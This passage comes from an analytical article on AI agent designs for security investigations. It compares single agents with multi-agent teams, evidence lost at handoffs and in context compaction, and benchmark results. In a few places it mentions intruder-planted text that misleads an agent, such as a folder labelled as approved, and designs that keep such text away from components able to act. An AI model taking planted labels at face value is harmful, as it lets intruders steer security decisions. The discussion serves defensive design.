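The effect of irrelevant text also depends on what counts as a failure. In an earlier trial, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems preceded by irrelevant text. It got 5.5% of the answers wrong with almost no extra text and 6.0% wrong with about 63,000 tokens of it, a difference well within chance. But the instructions at the very top asked for a final line in a set format, and the share of answers without that line rose from zero to 25.5%. A security agent with the same weakness might identify the theft correctly but fail to follow an instruction to ask before locking a finance account.

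The model is stylised, as its title indicates. It assumes that steps fail independently, that context grows at a steady rate, and that all handoffs carry the same penalty. For security work, the most doubtful assumption is that one failed step ruins the whole task, because an investigator who misses a record at 02:20 may still find it at 02:30.

### Going back to the logs

Supporters of integration can reasonably reply that compaction shortens the agent's context but leaves the logs unchanged. If the agent doubts whether the sign-in and the download belong together, it can fetch the original records and check the session number again. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the new query adds evidence missing from the shortened context.

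A later stage in a pipeline often lacks this option. The firm's correlator could not retrieve anything beyond the two alerts it received. The day-shift investigator could search the logs, but most of the files were gone by the time she did. An agent or a shared-record team could have run the same search within minutes.

How much this helps depends on whether the agent notices that something is missing. A formula that Anchan and Sen use for a checker that orders one retry fits the case well. Let e be the chance that the first search misses a record, q the chance that the agent notices the omission, and r the chance that the second search misses the record too. The chance of ending up without it is then

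e(1 − q) + eqr

If each of the two searches misses the record 20% of the time, an agent that never notices the omission ends up without the record in 20% of cases. An agent that notices half of its omissions ends up without it in 12% of cases, and one that notices 90% of them in 5.6%.

Whatever causes an omission can also hide it. If a summary mentions only that the bookkeeper downloaded some design files overnight, a reader has no reason to suspect that a session number once linked the download to a strange sign-in. Anchan and Sen allow for this by lowering q when the checker shares the cause of the original mistake. They suspect that a checker with a fresh context would share fewer causes than an agent reviewing its own work, but they say this is not yet established. If they are right, a shared-record team gains more from access to the logs than a single agent does, because its verifier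 can open the records without having read the misleading summary first, though the team would still have the disadvantages of handoffs.

Repeated queries take time and fill the context again, which weakens the agent's attention in later steps. They also work much better against some losses than others. They can restore what compaction removed if the firm still has the logs. They can recover a lead that the agent dropped too early only if something makes the agent reopen the case. An agent without permission to read the network logs will get the same refusal the second time. And if the intruder has named a folder "backup job, approved by IT", a second query will return the same name, so the agent would have to check it against a source that the intruder could not alter, such as the firm's backup schedule.

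## The case for keeping some handoffs, and side-by-side tests of the designs

The engineering firm lost 6 gigabytes of data because of the finance director's veto, but the veto also protected the payroll from a mistaken lockout. Some designers draw on cases like this to argue that, although every handoff loses something, a defence should keep the handoffs whose benefits outweigh the loss.

One benefit of a handoff is less noise, since an investigator who receives forty relevant records will probably reason better than one who has to search through a whole night's logs. A handoff also lets somebody check a conclusion without having followed the reasoning that led to it. And it can limit the damage from a mistake. If the agent that reads the logs can only request a lockout, and separate software with fixed rules decides whether to carry it out, one misread record cannot by itself stop the payroll.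 This separation can also keep text planted by an intruder away from the component that can act.

On this view, it matters less how many handoffs a defence has than what each one removes.

### When a shorter message helps

In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) express the noise argument mathematically. They use the information bottleneck, a method from information theory for finding the shortest message that still contains what the recipient needs.

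Suppose one agent finishes its part of a task and writes a note, m, for the next. Let M be everything in the first agent's context, X the instructions and data the next agent already has, and Y what it has to work out. If notes could be any length, the first agent could forward M, and the team could do whatever a single agent does. Any difference between a team and a single agent following the same plan must therefore come from what the notes leave out.

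Some of what they leave out is relevant to the next agent. Yu and colleagues call this the relay information loss:

Δ = I(M;Y|X) − I(m;Y|X)

The total amount left out, relevant or not, is H(M|m), the uncertainty about M that remains for someone who has read only the note. The gain from using the note is then

G = H(M|m) − βΔ

The number β sets how much a bit of lost relevant information matters compared with a bit of context removed. Yu and colleagues assume that β is higher for more capable models. A weak model has trouble with a long context and benefits from a shorter one. A strong model can find what it needs in a long context, so shortening helps it less, and it could have made good use of the facts that the note omits.

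The same note can help a weak model and harm a strong one. Suppose a note removes 1,000 bits of context but loses 10 bits of relevant information. The gain is 1,000 − (50 × 10) = 500 for a weak model with β = 50, and 1,000 − (200 × 10) = −1,000 for a strong model with β = 200.

When a note loses nothing relevant, G is 1,000 for both models, so it doesn't directly show why the stronger model should gain less. Dividing G by β expresses the gain in bits of relevant information. Removing 1,000 bits of clutter is worth 20 of those bits to the weak model, 5 to the strong one, and none to the ideal single agent in Tran and Kiela's proof.

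Yu and colleagues tested the idea with three models on five sets of tasks. They gave a single agent and a team the same sequence of subtasks and the same step limit. The single agent could see everything throughout, while each team member saw only its own subtask and a note. The table shows the team's lead in percentage points, with the weakest model on the left.

| Task | What the note must carry | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
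|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Where an object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts) | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner, common-sense checks | Little, as most checks concern one part of the trip | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop (choosing a product) | Prices, features and pages visited | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | Details of the whole trip | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
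| WorkBench (office tasks) | Exact identifiers, times and earlier results | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

The team scored higher with every model when a short note was enough, though by less than three points with the strongest. The strongest model did better with the full context when the next agent needed more detail, and much better on the hard travel constraints. Security investigations often resemble WorkBench, because the conclusion can depend on an exact identifier such as the bookkeeper's session number.

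These results somewhat overstate the team's advantage, because the single agent had to follow the team's plan. A single agent that planned for itself did about as well as the team on ALFWorld with the strongest model (90.3% against 89.5%), and beat it on WebShop with GPT-4o-mini (35.3% against 30.3%). On ALFWorld, only the weakest model still did much better in the team, completing 54.5% of the tasks compared with 36.6% as a single agent.

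The researchers also deliberately removed needed facts from the notes. Success on ALFWorld fell by 1.5 points with each of the two weaker models and by 5.2 with the strongest, as the theory predicts. On WebShop, however, it fell by 7.8 points with GPT-4o-mini and by only 1.0 with the strongest model. Omitting relevant facts clearly does harm, but the link with a model's ability is less certain. Yu and colleagues inferred β from general capability rather than measuring it, and they used each task's structure to judge how much detail it needs.

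### What a second check is worth

A second checker can catch most of what the first one misses if their mistakes are independent. Suppose an investigator and a verifier each miss 10% of attacks, and either can raise the alarm. Out of 1,000 attacks, the investigator misses 100. The verifier then misses 10 of those 100, so together they miss 1% of all attacks.

If the verifier is certain to repeat half of the investigator's 100 misses, it misses those 50 attacks plus 10% of the other 50. Together they miss 55 attacks, or 5.5%, more than five times as many as if their misses were independent. If s is the share of the investigator's misses that the verifier is certain to repeat, the combined miss rate is 0.1 × (s + 0.1 × (1 − s)).

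| Misses certain to be shared | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 25% | 3.25% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 9.1% |

Two agents can miss the same attack because they run on the same language model, read the same misleading summary, or lack access to the same logs. If both mistake an attacker's foreign sign-in for an employee on holiday, the second review adds cost and raises confidence in the wrong conclusion without improving security.

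The effect of a check also depends on who may overrule whom. If the verifier can only veto, the firm acts only when both agents agree, and the verifier cannot recover attacks that the investigator missed. If each agent catches 90% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, the pair would miss 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), compared with 10% for either alone. In return, the firm gets fewer false alarms. If each agent wrongly accepts 10% of harmless events, both accept only 1% of them, or 5.5% if half of those mistakes are shared. A veto therefore suits an action such as locking a finance account, while a search for intruders needs a checker that can add leads.

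### Four agents around one store of evidence

*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) combines a filter with a check. The filter, a conventional detector with no language model, first reads the audit logs, which record how programs, files and network connections affect one another. It has learned how each kind of program normally behaves, so it flags a process that has the name of a web server but searches the disk like a file-finding tool.

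On one test dataset of about 268,000 items, the detector flagged 19 that belonged to an attack and 1,941 that did not. A person would find that many false alarms exhausting, but the detector filters out more than 99% of the material, and language models can investigate the rest. In doing so, it also missed 53 items that belonged to the attack.

Four agents then work as a shared-record team:

- The Analyst decides whether a flagged item is really part of an attack. It compares the item with records of harmless behaviour, both by programs of the same name and by programs that act in a similar way.
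- The Investigator studies the events around each confirmed item and proposes new leads, which the Analyst must approve before they enter the shared store.
- The Leader tries to arrange the confirmed items into a complete attack and looks for gaps. If an intruder reached a second machine but nobody has found a stolen password, it sends the others to look for one. It can also challenge an item that doesn't fit.
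- The Reporter writes up the result for human analysts.

The Analyst can veto, but the Investigator and the Leader can reopen the search, which avoids the worst effect of a pure veto. The work ends when the attack has no obvious gaps or the Leader runs out of hypotheses that the others can test.

Yan and colleagues ran ProvAgent on five days of simulated attacks from exercises by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The attacks left 49 known indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a malicious file or an address that the attacker used. ProvAgent's detector found 14 of them, and its agents' investigation raised the total to 40 with GPT-5.2 and 33 with DeepSeek-V3.2. An older system, OCR-APT, uses a language model in a fixed sequence that mainly discards alerts. On the two days for which they compared it, OCR-APT with GPT-5.2 started with 13 indicators and ended with 6. To recover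 evidence that a filter missed, an investigator needs to be able to return to the logs, not only discard alerts.

The best evidence about checking comes from an experiment in which researchers removed both sets of harmless examples. The Analyst then kept confirming whatever the Investigator sent, and the search grew until it used up the computing resources. To be a useful check, the Analyst therefore needed evidence that the Investigator did not have; being a separate agent was not enough. Removing only one set of examples had little effect. On three of the days, with DeepSeek, the agents found 18 or 15 of 22 indicators, depending on which set was removed, compared with 16 when they had both.

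Yan and colleagues do not compare the four agents with a single agent that has the same logs and examples, so their results cannot show that dividing the work into roles helped. The design also creates a new gap at midnight because it treats each day separately, so an intrusion that lasts several days would appear as several unrelated fragments. And because it assumes that all of a day's alerts belong to one attack, two intruders on the same day might appear as one.

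### Taking the network map out of the language model

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) puts the handoff in a different place. It argues that a language model is the wrong tool for reasoning about which machines an intruder can reach. A medium-sized company may have tens of thousands of machines and over a million connections a day, too many to fit in any context window. A model that sees only part of this network has to guess whether isolating a given machine would cut the intruder off.

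Their system stores the network as a graph, with machines and accounts as points and sign-ins as the lines between them. It works in this order:

1. A simple rule raises an alert when one machine makes more than 25 sign-ins within 10 seconds.
2. A neural network takes the part of the graph within two connections of that machine and compresses it into 64 numbers.
3. A policy, a small program trained by trial and error, uses those numbers to choose one of five moves. It can query the machine's security software, the directory of accounts, the firewall or a database of known threats, or it can stop and give a verdict.
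4. A fixed rule blocks the verdict until at least two sources support it.
5. A language model explains the recommendation in plain words, and another checks whether it cites enough evidence.
6. A person approves any action with serious consequences, such as disconnecting a machine.

The language model can do little harm here because it mostly explains other components' decisions. Vallabhaneni and colleagues also describe an unalterable log of every decision and a script for undoing each proposed action. In one passage they require a person to approve every change to the network, but in another they let the system carry out reversible measures, such as quarantining a mailbox, once the checking model confirms them.

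On eight days of data not used to train the policy, the system had a precision of 0.91 (the share of its reported evidence that was real) and a recall of 0.87 (the share of real attack evidence that it found). A rival detector, LMDetect, had a lower precision of 0.86 but a higher recall of 0.99, according to its developers. The median time from the first suspicious sign-in to a written recommendation was 6.3 seconds, of which the language model's explanation took 3.8 seconds and the policy's choice took 0.04. That excludes the time a person takes to read the recommendation and decide what to do.

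These figures show that the design works quickly on the kind of attack it was built for, but not that it beats a language model that reasons about the network itself, because Vallabhaneni and colleagues did not test one. The alert rule would miss the bookkeeper's intruder, who signed in once. The investigation would also have to find the bookkeeper's session number some other way, because it cannot be recovered from 64 numbers that describe the shape of a network.

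### Five designs on the same simulated attacks

In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in security. They work for the security vendor Legion Security and built a simulator that fills an imaginary company's logs with sign-ins, emails, file operations, network traffic and other events, then hides an attack among them. The simulator also adds harmless events that look like attacks, in which people work late at night, sign in while travelling, copy many files at once or mistype a password several times. The bookkeeper's case contains two of these patterns.

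A security expert wrote 74 attack scenarios for the simulator. Four are single actions that take minutes, 44 unfold over hours, and 26 last for days. The agent begins with a short alert that names, for example, one email address, and has to find the rest.

The researchers ran all 74 scenarios in a simulated healthcare company with over 300 employees and 600,000 events, and half of them in a larger company with over two million events. They ran each scenario five times per company with GPT-5.5 and compared five designs:

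- *Direct* lets one agent alternate freely between reasoning and searching.
- *ReAct* makes it write out a thought before each search.
- *See-Plan-Act* makes it alternate between planning and carrying out the plan.
- *Reflexion* adds a critic, which looks for gaps in a draft report and sends the agent back to fill them.
- *Multi-Agent* has a coordinator that assigns work to specialists in areas such as email, identity and cloud services, each with tools for its own area only.

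Each design could call the language model up to 20 times. Across designs and companies, the agents' searches found 89% to 97% of the attack events. Their reports listed 82% to 88% of the true indicators, which here were internet addresses, domains, links and email addresses. Precision was only 61% to 72%, so roughly a third of the indicators they reported were unrelated to the attack. A firm that blocked every address on such a list would cut off many legitimate ones. Amouyal and colleagues conclude that this level of precision would make it difficult to let agents work unsupervised.

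They also tested fixed playbooks, in which software runs a set series of searches for each type of alert and a language model writes a report at the end. The agents did significantly better on recall and on a score that combines recall with precision. This supports the claim that it helps to choose each search based on what the last one found.

Extra noise had little effect. Tripling the number of misleading harmless events lowered ReAct's precision from 0.69 to 0.67 and its event recall from 0.91 to 0.90. Tripling the volume of ordinary events lowered them to 0.65 and 0.89. An agent that searches a database reads only what its searches return, so much of the added noise may never have entered its context. This weakens the case for a separate filter, at least when an alert already gives the agent a starting point.

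The agents had more trouble with attacks that contained no obvious anomaly. In one scenario, criminals diverted a company's invoice payments through plausible emails spread over several weeks, and agents came across 37% to 76% of the events. They noticed the first suspicious message but did not follow what happened later in other systems. In another scenario, a user granted access to a malicious app that stole data slowly, and the agents found 44% of the events.

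Insider theft was also hard to detect. Agents found 50% to 66% of the events when an employee downloaded large numbers of files before resigning, and 56% to 83% when an employee stole source code. Every action used a valid password and permitted access, so an investigator can recognise the theft only by comparing the person's behaviour with their normal behaviour, which the agents did not do reliably. ProvAgent's library of harmless behaviour addresses a similar weakness, though Yan and colleagues built it for programs rather than people.

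### One agent against a team

Amouyal and colleagues ran four further models on every scenario, once each. The table compares Direct with Multi-Agent, giving the single agent's score first.

| Model | Attack events found | Expected findings reported | Indicator recall | Indicator precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.91 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
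| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.37 | 0.75 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.56 / 0.40 |

With every model, the single agent found more of the attack events, while the team reported more of the indicators. This is possible because one event can reveal an address that appears in many others. A team whose specialists each submit a list may also include more true indicators because it reports more of everything, which would explain the team's lower precision with three of the models. Gemini doesn't fit this explanation because its team had better precision, but that team reported only 37% of the conclusions that a competent investigator should reach.

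Neither design is clearly better overall. On the harmonic mean of indicator recall and precision, a common combined score, the team does much better with Gemini (0.89 against 0.73) and slightly better with Terra (0.80 against 0.77). The two designs are about even with Luna, and the single agent does better with Opus (0.67 against 0.57). The single agent also did better on events, which matter more to a firm that wants to reconstruct what the intruder did.

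It is also unclear what the table compares. Amouyal and colleagues write in the text that the extra models ran ReAct, Direct and See-Plan-Act, but the table's columns are labelled Direct, ReAct and Multi-Agent. If the text is right, the "team" is a single agent that plans before it acts. The scores do not show which label is correct, because a score between 0.94 and 1.00 would be unexpected for either design. In the main experiment with GPT-5.5, none of the five designs had an indicator recall above 0.88. The researchers also left out runs that ended in an error, which could favour a design that fails often. Until they resolve the mismatch, the comparison is weak evidence about teams.

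### What a larger study adds

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team across a wider range of work. Its 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, design and task. The tasks include financial analysis, web research, software repair and a planning game, but no security investigations like those a SOC carries out.

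Averaged over all the tasks, the teams did almost exactly as well as the single agents, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%. This work is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. On the planning game, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the teams between 17.0% and 34.6%. Each step in the game depends on the one before, and the teams used much of their budget discussing steps that a single agent took without discussion.

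Agents investigating an intrusion can search the sign-in, file and network records at the same time, but they must trace a session from a stolen password to a file-sharing site step by step. This suggests splitting up the searches while keeping the reasoning that connects their results in one place.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that stronger models gain less from handoffs. The effect was no longer firmly established when Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six sets of tasks, but the 45% rule was right for 94% of 16 model and task pairings from the two sets they added. The LEGION agents found far more than 45% of attack events when working alone, and the team found fewer than they did, as the rule would predict. But finding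 an event is not the same as completing a task, so the match may be a coincidence.

Kim and colleagues report that mistakes were amplified 17.2 times in teams whose members worked separately without checking each other, and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. In the revised version, they explain that these figures estimate the extra computing caused by coordination failures, not how much more often the teams failed. The unchecked teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agents' rate of 53.4%, and the coordinated teams failed on 53.7%. Amplification had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

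Their breakdown of mistakes is better evidence for keeping a check. Agents sometimes failed to use a fact they had already established, such as a name or an earlier result. The baseline rate of this mistake was 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% in teams with a coordinator that reviewed the work. Coordination also caused mistakes of its own, at a rate of 1.8% in those teams and 12.4% in a more complex design that also let the members talk to one another. One well-placed check seems to help, while further channels of communication can do more harm than good.

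### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A test can isolate the effect of the design only if little else differs. Both designs need the same language model, since a better model could make up for a worse design. They need the same number of tokens, because a design that uses more computation may win for that reason alone. They also need the same tools and logs, or one may find evidence the other could not have seen.

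Permissions matter just as much. If only the integrated agent could disable accounts without asking the finance director, it would save the engineering firm 6 gigabytes of data because of its permissions rather than its design.

| Study | Same model | Computing | Tools and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | Yes | Same budget of thinking tokens | Same questions, no tools |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | Same maximum number of steps | Same tasks |
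| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Same maximum number of rounds | Same tools |
| Amouyal and colleagues | Yes | Limit of 20 model calls | Same logs, but each specialist has fewer tools |

Equal numbers of steps or calls do not guarantee equal computation, since one call can be much longer than another. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the tokens used for reasoning. But their coordinated teams succeeded about as often as single agents, with only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so the matched budget apparently excludes many of the tokens used for coordination. In LEGION, a shared limit of 20 calls would leave six specialists with about three each, while a separate limit for each specialist would give the team far more computation than the single agent.

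The table omits ProvAgent and SENTINEL-RL because neither study compares a team with a single agent. Yan and colleagues gave OCR-APT the same language models as ProvAgent, which makes their comparison fairer than SENTINEL-RL's, which uses figures reported by the rival systems' developers.

LEGION comes closest to a fair test for security, but its agents only investigate and report. No study in the table lets its agents contain an attack in a company's network, so none can show whether one design stops a theft sooner when both have the same authority.

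A test with equal permissions would still miss part of the case for handoffs. Some designers deny a specialist the power to disable accounts, which helps only when the specialist is wrong. If a test counts only the attacks that each design finds, this restriction will look like a handicap. A better test would also count wrongful lockouts and the hours of work lost to them. It would run each design twice, once with equal permissions and once with the limits its designers intended, so that a buyer could see how many more files attackers steal under those limits and how many mistakes the limits prevent.

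## How much evidence is lost between the logs and the agent's report

An agent has to find evidence of an attack before it can stop it, but an organisation's logs are far too large for it to read in full. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence is lost as a result in *APTInvestBench*. They based 56 simulated intrusions on published reports of real ones, and hid each one in the ordinary activity of a simulated network.

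The 56 scenarios contain 16.4 million log records, or about 293,000 each. If a record takes 100 tokens, one scenario would take about 29 times the space in a one-million-token context window. Only about 190 records per scenario come from the attack, and they would take 19,000 tokens, or 2% of the window. The agent therefore has plenty of room for the evidence if it can identify which records to fetch.

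Real records can be much longer than 100 tokens. When Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) sent raw logs straight to language models in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, only 158 of one incident's 3,694 log entries fitted into Claude Sonnet 4's context window. At 100 tokens each, those 158 entries would have used less than 16,000 tokens, a small part of that window. They were the earliest entries, and most recorded computers starting up normally. The model identified the victim's machine from them but missed the attacker's servers, which appeared only later in the logs.

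### Counting what survives each step

In each of Wang and colleagues' tests, the agent starts with three leads, one from the attack and two from ordinary activity. It can search the logs and open records, but it cannot change anything. It then writes a report that lists the attacker's actions and cites the records that support each one.

The researchers decided in advance which records would prove each action. For example, one record might show that process 4312 created a malicious file, and another that process 4312 was the web server. The agent needs both to prove that the web server created the file. The sign-in and the download in the bookkeeper's case are another such pair. The agent gets credit for any combination of records that proves the action. With complete logs, 70% of the provable actions need at least two records.

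The benchmark counts attack actions at four points:

- N is the number of actions in the attack.
- R is the number that the available logs can prove.
- O is the number that the records returned by the agent's searches can prove.
- K is the number that the records cited in its report can prove.

The share of the attack that the final report proves is then a product of three fractions:

K/N = (R/N) · (O/R) · (K/O)

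R/N is low when the organisation did not collect or keep the evidence, which is a problem of access. O/R is low when the agent fails to find evidence that exists, and K/O is low when it finds the evidence but leaves it out of the report.

Wang and colleagues gave eleven language models the same 47 cases. The cases came from ten of the scenarios, some with complete logs and some with part of the logs removed. For every 100 attack actions, the available logs could prove 82. The agents retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of those, or 36 actions, and cited enough for 56% of the 36, which leaves 20:

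0.818 × 0.443 × 0.564 = 0.204

The agents' final reports lacked sufficient evidence for 80 actions. The logs did not contain enough evidence for 18 of these, the agents failed to find the evidence for 46, and they found the evidence for 16 but did not cite it. Wang and colleagues usually exclude the 18, since no agent could have proved them, and report that the agents cited sufficient evidence for 25.0% of the actions that could be proved from the logs.

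The average conceals large differences between models. The table gives the number of actions out of 100 that each could still prove.

| Model | From the available logs | From the records it retrieved | From the records it cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 82 | 15 | 4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 82 | 37 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 47 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82 | 57 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82 | 62 | 39 |
| Average of all eleven | 82 | 36 | 20 |

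Even the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, missed many of the actions that the logs could prove. In the 43 cases where the logs could prove at least three actions, it proved at least one in 95% of its reports, at least half in 44%, and all of them in none. It typically stopped about eight minutes into a case, after writing 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens each agent was allowed.

### What the agent gains by choosing its own searches

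With complete logs, Astra retrieved enough evidence for 80.3% of the actions that the logs could prove, and MiniMax-M3 for 59.0%. The fixed searches supplied with the three leads, run without follow-up, returned enough evidence for 16.4%.

This is good evidence for one part of the case for integration. An agent that chooses its next search after reading the last result finds much more than a fixed set of queries. The LEGION researchers also found this when they compared agents with playbooks. But a real pipeline would run far more than three searches, so an agent's advantage over a well-designed pipeline is probably smaller. The figures for complete logs also cover only 61 actions in eight cases.

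The agents did much worse when they had to combine records. Across all eleven models, they retrieved sufficient evidence for 60% of the actions that a single record could prove, and cited it for 43%. For actions that required two specific records, they retrieved both for 28% and cited both for 12%. The engineering firm's pipeline failed in the same way when it treated the sign-in and the download as unrelated, even though integrated agents are supposed to be good at connecting such records.

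### Evidence the agent found and left out

Some of the missing citations are minor. In a reconstruction of a 2019 intrusion by the group APT27, Astra retrieved enough evidence to prove all 13 of the attacker's actions but cited enough for only 10. For one of the other three, it cited a necessary record in the report's description of a program, which the scoring ignores, instead of with the action. For another, it cited the records of a program starting and loading a file but left out the record of the program ending. An analyst who read that report would still understand most of what happened.

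Other omissions matter more. In an investigation of an espionage attack called Spyder, MiniMax-M3 searched for a domain that the attacker had used and got back 22 records. Those records were enough to prove five of the attacker's actions, including the delivery of the first malicious file and the download of another archive, but the agent's report did not cite enough evidence for any of them. The report also described a harmless command on one computer as an attack on a server. The logs contained enough evidence to prove nine of the attacker's actions. The agent retrieved enough for six of them and cited enough for one.

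The strict scoring explains part of the gap between retrieving and citing. When Wang and colleagues gave credit for citing any one relevant record, GPT-5.5's score rose from 41.4% to 50.7%, so it had still cited nothing relevant for about half of the actions. The retrieval scores may be too high, because a record counts as retrieved even if the agent saw only a shortened preview. An agent can also cite the right records and draw the wrong conclusion from them. One report cited two real connections but claimed that the malware made contact every ten minutes, when the connections were 75 minutes apart.

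A SOC can easily overlook this kind of loss. A responder who receives the Spyder report would have no reason to look for the archive the attacker downloaded, even though the agent's search had returned the record. The firm would have a handoff gap between the agent and the responder.

### How much a better model helps

Part of the loss moves from retrieval to reporting when a model retrieves more evidence. Across the 47 cases, the logs contained enough evidence to prove 278 actions. GPT-5.5 retrieved sufficient evidence for 161 of them and cited it for 115, while Astra retrieved it for 210 and cited it for 134. Astra therefore retrieved sufficient evidence for 49 more actions than GPT-5.5 but proved only 19 more in its reports, because it left out the evidence for 30 more.

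However, Astra was about as good as GPT-5.5 at writing reports. On 38 actions for which every model had retrieved sufficient evidence, GPT-5.5 cited enough for 79% and Astra for 76%. Astra's searches had found more of the actions that need two records, and both models cited enough for only about half of those. This made Astra's reports harder to write, but they were still more complete overall.

The software around a model can also change where evidence is lost. Wang and colleagues ran MiniMax-M3 in four frameworks, the programs that turn a model into an agent. In OpenAI's Codex, the model retrieved sufficient evidence for 42.8% of the actions and cited it for 29.6%. In a simpler framework called Ref-ReAct, it retrieved sufficient evidence for fewer actions (36.5%) but cited it for more (32.3%).

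Ref-ReAct achieved this largely by citing about twice as many records for each action it proved, which keeps more evidence but gives the analyst more to read. When the researchers randomly removed citations so that the reports had the same number, Ref-ReAct's score fell to 14.2%, the lowest of the four, while Codex scored 20.7%.

The four frameworks scored similarly, between 27.1% and 32.3%, and the choice of incidents might explain the differences. This is the closest the benchmark comes to supporting the strong claim that the total loss stays the same. But each framework runs a single agent, so the results don't show whether a pipeline or a shared-record team would lose as much.

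### A steady average can hide changing results

A firm also needs to know whether its agent would find the same evidence if conditions changed slightly. Wang and colleagues compared reports written from complete logs with reports written only from endpoint logs, the records each computer keeps of its own activity. They counted only the 41 actions that could be proved from either set alone, which gives 451 results for the eleven models.

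| | Proved with endpoint logs only | Not proved with endpoint logs only |
|---|---|---|
| Proved with complete logs | 80 | 44 |
| Not proved with complete logs | 37 | 290 |

With complete logs, the agents proved 124 of the 451 actions (27.5%). With endpoint logs alone, they proved 117 (25.9%). They no longer proved 44 of the original 124 (35.5%), but the total fell by only 1.6 percentage points because they proved 37 others. Those 37 don't help a responder who needs to know about one of the 44.

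In 32 of the 44 cases, the agent did not retrieve enough evidence the second time. In the other 12, it retrieved the evidence but did not cite it. One agent had first searched a single computer's records and found that a web server had created a malicious file. When the network logs were missing, it tried to search a web-access log that was no longer there and never returned to the computer's records, which had not changed.

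Chance may explain much of this. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the results vary when an agent investigates identical logs twice. In another comparison, they removed only background records and left the evidence intact, yet the agents still failed to prove 21 of 81 previously proved actions (26%). That comparison covered a somewhat different set of actions, so subtracting 26% from 35.5% would not give the effect of the missing logs. But it suggests that an agent can investigate nearly the same data in a different way and reach a noticeably different account of the attack.

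Two imperfect investigations can therefore be worth more than one. Together, the reports in the table prove 161 of the 451 results, or 35.7%, compared with 27.5% for the reports from complete logs alone. But the benefit is limited because the agents often missed the same actions both times. They missed 290 actions twice, compared with about 242 if the misses had been independent. Some of the overlap comes from the weaker models, which proved very little in either condition.

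### Evidence that never reaches the model

Cadet and colleagues studied a simpler system, in which the language model doesn't choose the searches. Prewritten queries summarise the logs into ranked lists, such as the addresses with the most connections. For each question, retrieval software selects the seven best-matching summaries, and the model answers from those. The researchers tested the system on 17 malware incidents, using 129 questions such as which computer was infected and which servers the attacker controlled.

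One failure came from a query that returned only the top ten results. The incident involved more than ten attacker addresses, and the query dropped the eleventh before it reached any model. Cutting off a ranked list is particularly risky in security because a careful intruder generates little traffic and tends to rank low. The bookkeeper's intruder similarly escaped notice by sending the files slowly.

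Another failure came from a limit on the length of the prompt, the text the system sends to the model. In an incident with three infected computers, raising the limit from 20,000 to 60,000 characters increased recall from 27% to 98%. In a different incident, Claude Sonnet 4's recall rose from 50% to 100% when the system gave it seven summaries instead of three.

These losses are easy to repair, though they look serious in the results. A top-ten cut-off or a prompt limit is a fixed number in a program that an engineer can find and change, whereas a model words a summary differently each time.

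Sending the model more text eventually stops improving recall. Claude's average recall was 39% with one summary, 72% with three, and 94% with both seven and fourteen. Recall for Meta's Llama 3.1 fell slightly, from 81% with seven summaries to 78% with fourteen.

The models also differed in how well they used the summaries they had. On the 42 questions whose answers the system had spread over several summaries, Claude had a recall of 89%, while four OpenAI models had 47% to 53%. The OpenAI models usually cited only one summary, so they probably left evidence they had unused.

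All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. They range from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to GPT-5.2 from late 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model would miss. Within this group, the newest model was only slightly better than the oldest, with GPT-5.2 averaging 68% recall and GPT-4 averaging 67%. A newer model would not recover the addresses lost to the cut-offs, because the system drops them before the model reads anything.

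### What compaction has to lose

A long investigation can also lose evidence after the agent has read it. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how current agents compact a conversation by replacing earlier parts with a summary. Compaction usually starts when the conversation reaches a set share of the context window, for example 95%, and the language model itself writes the summary. Some agents first delete the results of old tool calls, which takes less time and money. The full history usually remains on disk, but the model no longer reads it.

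The agent could instead write a new summary from the full history for every question, but this would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, enough time for the bookkeeper's intruder to send out another 1.7 gigabytes.

The agent therefore has to write the summary before it knows what it will need. Tirmazi and colleagues compare this to a standard problem in computer science involving Alice and Bob. Alice has the full history and sends Bob one message. Bob then receives a question that Alice has not seen and has to answer it from her message alone.

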